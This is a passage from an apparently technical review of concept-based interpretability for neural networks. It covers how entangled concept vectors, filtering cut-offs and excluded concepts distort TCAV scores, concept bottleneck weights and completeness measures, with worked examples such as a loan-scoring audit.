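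High agreement also doesn't show that a vector measures the concept it is named after. *E-TCAV* checks its vectors on three networks that classify photographs of faces as blond or not blond. About 99% of the blond people in the dataset wear no necktie, so the networks might use a necktie as evidence that someone isn't blond. The difference-of-means CAV for "necktie" scored 1.0 for the class "not blond" at every layer tested, which the paper takes as evidence that the direction is correct. But people with neckties are mostly men, and a vector that measured "man" instead could give the same scores at every layer if few blond people in the dataset are men.

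### When someone alters the examples

Someone could also cause these errors on purpose. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to the concept pictures can make an important concept look irrelevant, or an unrelated one look important. The effect varied with the concept, class and layer. They repeated the analysis with 70 reference sets, so using new random pictures does not fix a problem in the concept set. An auditor who receives concept pictures from the company under review should collect a second set independently and compare the results.

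### Could the entanglement be real?

A defender of CAVs can reply that a network may have no separate representation of red. If red and triangle always occurred together in training, training did not require the network to distinguish them, and a CAV that combines them describes the network correctly. Insisting on a pure "red" vector would then impose a human distinction on the network. The vectors for red and triangle became more similar as their association in the training data grew stronger, which fits this reply.

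It also fits the opposite explanation, that the examples are at fault. If the red examples come from a dataset in which only triangles are red, every red example is also a triangle, and the difference of means will include triangles even if the network keeps colour and shape apart. The analyst can first check for entanglement by testing the "red" vector on pictures without any red. If it gives blue triangles higher values than blue squares, it responds to triangles. Two further checks help to identify the cause:

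| Check | If the network combines the concepts | If only the examples combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the "red" CAV from pictures in which red is equally common on every shape | The vector still responds to triangles | The response to triangles disappears |
| Recolour a striped square from blue to red and leave its shape unchanged | The score for striped triangles rises, if the network uses the combined feature | The score does not rise |

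The first check resembles the species balancing in Schnoor and colleagues' bird experiment and Jennah and colleagues' control for atrial fibrillation. Balancing works only for concepts the analyst has thought of and labelled. The second check doesn't depend on a CAV, but a network that was never trained on red squares may respond to them unpredictably.

Even when the entanglement is real, the label "red" is misleading. A reader who sees that "red" matters to striped triangles will assume that the network treats red differently from triangles. The report should name the combined concept, "red or triangular", because the network does not distinguish between the two.

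### An experiment with known directions

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the training data and the concept examples independently. They would train networks on shapes in which 0%, 50%, 90% or 100% of red objects are triangles, with other colours balancing any excess of triangles. For each network, they would build one "red" CAV from balanced examples and another from examples in which colour and shape are associated as in the training data. Pairs of pictures that differ only in colour would give the true direction and effect on each class score.

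If the balanced CAVs turned towards "triangle" as the association in the training data grew, the network would be combining the concepts. If only the unbalanced CAVs turned, the cause would be the examples. The researchers could also check whether vectors with higher accuracy, smaller p-values or better agreement between layers were closer to the true direction. Any test that didn't predict this closeness would be a poor basis for trusting that a vector measures the concept it is named after.

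The same pairs would show whether the concept has a single direction. Changing a blue square to red may move the activations one way, and changing a blue triangle to red may move them another. If these movements have little in common, no single CAV can represent "red", however the analyst computes it. To make such pairs from real photographs, researchers would need to edit one feature without changing the rest. That is fairly easy for a timestamp or a ruler, but much harder for irregular blood vessels in a skin lesion.

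## What leaving concepts out does to the reported explanation

Analysts usually drop a concept whose vector is inaccurate, unstable or entangled. The effect on the rest of the explanation depends on whether the method tests concepts one at a time or fits them together.

### Concepts tested one at a time

TCAV computes each score from a single vector, so dropping "savannah" leaves the score for "striped" unchanged, except with relative CAVs, which use the other concepts as the reference set. Dropping a concept does change the ranking. If "savannah" scored 0.95 and "striped" 0.90, a reader who sees only the score for "striped" will take stripes to be the network's main evidence for zebras.

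Dropping concepts also changes how many tests the analyst corrects for, which can change whether a remaining concept passes even though its p-value stays the same. In the earlier Benjamini-Hochberg example, five of ten concepts passed. Suppose the analyst had first dropped the four with p-values of 0.20 or more because their probes were inaccurate. The limit for the sixth-smallest p-value, 0.034, would rise from 0.030 to 0.050, and that concept would pass too. If the analyst had instead dropped the two concepts with the smallest p-values, the concept with a p-value of 0.021 would no longer pass.

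### Concepts fitted together

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models and similar methods fit the weights of all the concepts at once. Suppose the output is exactly A + B, where both concepts are standardised (average 0, variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.6. Part of B is then predictable from A:

B = 0.6A + a remainder uncorrelated with A

output = A + B = 1.6A + the same remainder

If the analyst removes B and fits the model again, the weight of A rises from 1.0 to 1.6. The new fit still explains 80% of the variation in the output, so nothing looks wrong. For any two standardised concepts,

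reported weight of A = true weight of A + correlation × true weight of B

| True weight of A | True weight of B | Reported weight of A without B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.2 |

Leaving a concept out can give a substantial weight to another concept that has no influence, or make a concept that raises the output appear to lower it. The remaining concepts' weights stay the same only if the removed concept is uncorrelated with them or had no weight.

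Excluding duplicate concepts can improve a joint explanation. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023) used a language model to propose concepts for each class, then deleted any concept whose name had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one already on the list. If two names describe the same thing and each has a weight of 0.5, deleting one gives the other a weight of 1.0, and the explanation is easier to read and just as accurate.

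### Why the surviving concepts look better than they are

A cut-off favours concepts whose probes scored above their true accuracy by chance. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 65% and the analyst tests it on 40 held-out examples. It passes a 70% cut-off if it gets at least 28 right, which happens about three times in ten. Whenever it passes, its reported accuracy is at least five points too high.

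| True accuracy | Chance of passing | Average reported accuracy when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 72.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 73.5% |
| 75% | 82% | 77.3% |

A reader can hardly tell the 60% probe from the 65% one, because the cut-off leaves out the results that would distinguish them. If 100 candidate concepts all had a true accuracy of 65%, the report would list about 31 of them, each with a measured accuracy of at least 70%.

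Applying the cut-off to one set of held-out examples and reporting the accuracy on another fixes this. The 65% probe still passes three times in ten, but when it does, its reported accuracy averages 65%. This requires a second set of labelled pictures. The same precaution applies to TCAV scores. An analyst who features a concept because of its high score should recompute the score with new concept pictures, not just new reference draws.

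### When filtering before a test is valid

Geneticists often test thousands of genes at once, so they have studied when it is legitimate to drop candidates before a significance test. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, compared the activity of 12,625 genes in 79 leukaemia patients, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. They first discarded genes whose activity varied little across all the patients, without considering who had the mutation, and then ran t-tests on the rest. This increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Discarding half the genes at random roughly halved the discoveries, so the gain did not come simply from running fewer tests.

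The procedure is valid when the filter and the test statistic are independent for genes with no real difference. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) states this condition in terms of p-values. The correction is biased unless the filter is equally likely to remove a gene with no real difference whatever its p-value.

Suppose an analyst has valid, independent p-values for 100 concepts, none of which matters to the class. The analyst keeps the 20 whose TCAV scores give the strongest evidence against the null and applies a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, which sets the threshold at 0.0025. Any p-value that small will almost certainly be among the 20, so the analyst has effectively tested all 100 at that threshold. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 22%, instead of the intended 5%. If the analyst had kept the 20 concepts with the most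 pictures, the chance would have been 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or just under 5%.

A filter can invalidate the test that follows it even if it ignores the class labels. Bourgon and colleagues give the example of a researcher who sorts patients into two clusters by gene activity, keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters, and then tests those genes for a difference between the labeled groups. If the clusters match the labeled groups, the filter and the test are the same calculation. Keeping only concepts whose vectors have a large dot product with the average zebra gradient would be the same mistake, because a concept's sensitivities are the dot products of its vector with the zebra gradients.

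Held-out accuracy is a borderline case. It has the advantage of not using the zebra score, but a more accurate probe may also give a vector that varies less between runs, and for the same average score, less variation gives a smaller p-value in the t-test. Irrelevant concepts that pass the accuracy filter could then have smaller p-values than those that fail it. An analyst could check this by applying the filter to real textures known to have no influence on the class, and seeing whether more than 5% of those that pass it are significant at 0.05.

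### What a missing concept can mean

A probe can fail because the layer does not encode the concept, but also because the analyst had too few examples, chose the wrong layer, or assumed that the concept has a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, criticise that last assumption. A network is trained to separate its classes, which does not require it to separate striped images from unstriped ones with a flat boundary.

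They illustrate this with four animals. Suppose the activations for a zebra are (1, 1), for a tiger (−1, −1), for a lion (1, −1) and for a cow (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can recognise every animal with a linear last step. But no line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones, and the difference of means is (0, 0), which has no direction. Going from a cow to a zebra raises the first activation by 2, while going from a lion to a tiger lowers it by 2. The stripes are still easy to detect, because the product of the two activations is positive for striped animals and negative for plain ones.

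Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the vector with a concept activation region, the part of activation space where examples with the concept are more common than examples without it. They find this region with a kernel classifier, which can draw curved boundaries because it classifies a point by its closeness to known examples. They compared this classifier with linear probes on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate on unseen examples, especially in the last layers.

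They also defined a TCAR score, the fraction of a class's images that fall inside the region. They then correlated each method's scores with the share of images in each class that people had labelled with the concept (1 is a perfect correlation).

| Network | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species | 0.86 | 0.52 |

For the digit 2, for example, TCAV missed the association with curved lines. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks learn such concepts as intended, despite the TCAV results. The evidence supports the claim that the networks encode these concepts, but not that they use them. TCAR also has an advantage in this comparison because it estimates how often a concept appears in a class.

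A curved boundary also makes it easier for the probe to learn the concept by itself, as Hewitt and Liang's one-layer network did with random tags. If a kernel classifier succeeds after a linear probe has failed, the result is therefore convincing only with a control task.

| Possible reason for the failure | How the analyst can check |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | Add pictures and see whether held-out accuracy keeps rising |
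| Wrong layer | Repeat the probe at several layers |
| Curved boundary | Try a kernel classifier, with a control task |
| Concept not encoded | No direct check; more plausible if all the others find nothing |

### Mistaking exclusion for absence

The distinction matters most when the missing concept is a legally protected attribute. Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a bank's loan-scoring network uses applicants' sex. Sex is not an input, but the network could infer it from occupation and working hours. The auditor trains a probe for "female", which classifies 25 of 40 held-out applicants correctly. This accuracy of 62.5% is below a 70% cut-off, so the concept is left out and the published explanation lists only income, debts and part-time work.

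The auditor hasn't shown that the network ignores sex, though many readers would conclude that it does. The 95% interval for the probe's accuracy runs from about 47% to 76%, so the test can't even show whether the layer encodes sex. The layer might encode it along a curved boundary, for instance if sex shifts the activations in opposite directions for part-time and full-time workers.

Removing a concept from a joint explanation could be worse, because some of its weight can shift to correlated concepts. If the loan score depended on sex but not on part-time work, and the two had a correlation of 0.6, removing sex would give part-time work 60% of the weight that sex had. Readers would mistake an effect of sex for an effect of working hours, which sounds like an ordinary business reason.

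Adding more examples may not make the TCAV score reliable. When Wenkmann and Garreau enlarged the concept sets for "female" and "male" in their income-prediction network, the vectors became steadier, but the score could still be noisy. When sex is an input, as in that dataset, an auditor can test its effect without the probe by changing each person's recorded sex and measuring how the output changes.

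### What happens when researchers change the list

To isolate the effect of exclusion, researchers must change only the concept list. The comparison between ADE20k and Pascal by Ramaswamy and colleagues does not do this, because the two datasets differ in their images as well as in which objects are labelled.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) attached a layer of named concepts to networks that control a simulated aircraft and a simulated car. The aircraft had four concepts, such as "climb" and "dive", and the car had three: "left", "right" and "straight". The researchers trained this layer so that the output would depend on the concepts that were present, and measured what share of the effect on the output came through those concepts, which would ideally be 100%.

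| Concept list | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.3% | 75.3% |
| One concept removed | 79.9 to 94.6% | 65.8 to 82.1% |
| Two concepts merged | 95.6 to 97.4% | 56.9 to 95.7% |
| Full, with 10% label noise | 71.6% | 61.8% |

For the aircraft, every removal made the explanation less faithful, by 3 to 17 points, while merging two concepts did little harm. For the car, either change could raise or lower faithfulness. The effect therefore depends on which concept is removed, and an average over removals would hide this. Label noise harmed the aircraft model more than any removal did, yet concept accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%, so an accuracy cut-off would not have detected the problem.

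These models were trained with the shortened list of concepts, whereas an analyst who drops a CAV does not change the network. There seems to be little direct evidence on how much a cut-off changes the explanation of a fixed network, and the arithmetic of joint weights is a better guide to that case than the aircraft results.

Rountree and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds using 112 concepts. They set each concept to "absent" in turn and recorded how much the output changed. Concepts labeled absent from the bird accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, so an explanation that listed only the features a bird has would omit more than half of it. They treat this as a fault in the model, but some of the reliance on absent concepts may be sensible, since the absence of red feathers is evidence against a cardinal.

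High accuracy does not show that a bottleneck model's concept list is complete. When a model learns from an incomplete list, the values of the remaining concepts can carry information about the missing ones, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares models trained on complete and incomplete lists. When training put little weight on learning the concepts correctly, leakage kept accuracy on the final task almost the same with either list. The incomplete list lowered accuracy only when training enforced the concepts more strictly. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) similarly reports that some concept models can use a very incomplete set of concepts to predict accurately how long a machine will keep working.

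Leaving concepts out can also make a model harder to correct. In a bottleneck model, a user can overwrite a wrong concept value, which should improve the prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that some leaky models stopped responding to such corrections when the concept list was incomplete, but did respond with all 112 bird concepts, though in one case only slightly. Adding an unnamed unit to learn the missing concept is not a dependable fix. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tried this on a toy task with one of three concepts missing, and concluded that the results call the interpretability of such models into question.

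### Measuring what the remaining concepts miss

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain little of what a network does. They proposed a completeness score for the whole set:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

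To find the accuracy from concept scores, the analyst computes how strongly each input matches every retained concept, trains a small network to turn those scores back into activations, and passes the activations through the rest of the original network. A completeness of 1 means the network reaches its usual accuracy using only the concept scores, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. In one experiment, a classifier of film reviews was 90% accurate and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so the four concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89%.

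Excluding one concept can make the whole explanation useless. Yeh and colleagues describe a network whose output is 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Completeness is 1 with all the concepts but falls to 0 if any one is excluded, because the rest don't help predict the output. TCAV might miss these concepts, because their positive and negative effects cancel out across inputs.

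To divide the credit, they use ConceptSHAP, which adds the concepts to an empty list in every possible order and averages how much completeness rises when each one joins. It is useful to compare this with the loss from removing a single concept, here for two concepts that matter only in combination and two that duplicate each other:

| Two concepts | Completeness with one | Completeness with both | Loss from removing one | ConceptSHAP of each |
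|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter only in combination | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

ConceptSHAP does not distinguish the two situations, although removing a concept does serious damage in one and none in the other. The loss from removing a concept can also mislead. Removing either duplicate alone causes no loss, so an analyst who dropped every concept with zero loss would delete both and be left with nothing. The safe procedure is to drop one concept, then recompute the losses before dropping another. *ReCBM* (2026) uses a related idea in its search for a compact list, ranking a concept higher if the prediction is sensitive to it and the other concepts cannot reconstruct it.

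High completeness doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows what the main term of the score, the accuracy from concept scores, amounts to for one yes-or-no concept and one yes-or-no prediction, coded as +1 and −1:

score = ½ + ½ × (|average prediction with the concept| × share of inputs with it + |average prediction without it| × share without it)

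Suppose savannah appears in half the photographs, and the network predicts "zebra" for 90% of those and for 20% of the rest. The average predictions are 0.8 and −0.6, so the score is ½ + ½ × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.85. The formula measures only how often savannah and the prediction occur together, so savannah would score 0.85 even if the network used only stripes. A long list can also be complete when its vectors mean nothing, as Schmalwasser and colleagues found with random directions. Completeness is better evidence that a list misses something than that the list is right, and an analyst should compare a list's completeness with that of an equal number of random vectors.

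### The cost of keeping weak concepts

Keeping every weak concept can also mislead, because some concepts in a long list will score high by chance. Suppose 100 concepts have no relation to a class, and their TCAV scores vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest score will be about 0.88 on average.

People can easily explain such a result. In an example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, the explanation of one "bedroom" prediction combines 37 concepts and gives "sky" a weight of 1.3, higher than "cushion" or "curtain". A reader may decide that the network is responding to bedroom windows. Nobody would have predicted this beforehand, and a negative weight for "sky" would have been just as easy to explain.

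Long explanations are a problem even when every concept in them is sound. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to identify which concepts were present in photographs and to predict the model's output from the explanation. With 8 concepts, participants recognised 72% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image, compared with 57% and 46 seconds with 32 concepts. The longer list did not improve their predictions, which were correct about 64% of the time with either list, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. Most participants preferred between 8 and 32 concepts, and the researchers recommend fewer than 32.

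Keeping a weak concept in a joint fit also only partly protects the other weights. In the A + B example, suppose the analyst keeps B but measures it with noise that has the same variance as B itself. The weights become 1.37 for A and 0.39 for B, when both should be 1. The noise moves A's weight more than halfway towards the 1.6 it would have if B were missing. A badly measured concept is in effect already partly excluded, and its small weight is due more to the measurement than to the network.

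A cut-off determines both which concepts go into the fit and which ones the reader sees first, but the analyst can still make these decisions separately. Fitting the model with and without the weak concepts shows how much the other weights depend on them. If the weight of part-time work changes from 0 to 0.6 when "female" is removed from the fit, the reader needs to know that, even if the probe for "female" is poor.

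### Testing cut-offs on networks and on readers

Researchers could measure the effect of exclusion by explaining networks whose true dependence on each concept they can find by editing the input, as with textures on clothes. They would compute every vector once and then change only the cut-off, for example from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%. At each cut-off they would record which concepts remain, how far the joint weights are from the true effects, how often a sign reverses, and how complete the list is. The test should include influential concepts with curved boundaries or few examples, so that the cut-off removes some concepts for reasons unrelated to their importance. If stricter cut-offs brought the weights closer to the true effects, the case for exclusion would be strong. If the errors first fell and then rose, the cut-off with the smallest errors would be a better choice than a conventional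 one.

A second experiment would test how readers interpret explanations of a network that uses a protected attribute. One group would see an explanation that silently omits the attribute, another would see the attribute listed as "not measured reliably", and a third would see its score with an error bar. All three groups would then say whether the network uses the attribute and how sure they are. If the first group were no more likely than the others to call the network unbiased, silent omission would be less dangerous than the loan example suggests. If the third group read a wide error bar as proof of discrimination, reporting every weak concept would have a serious drawback too.
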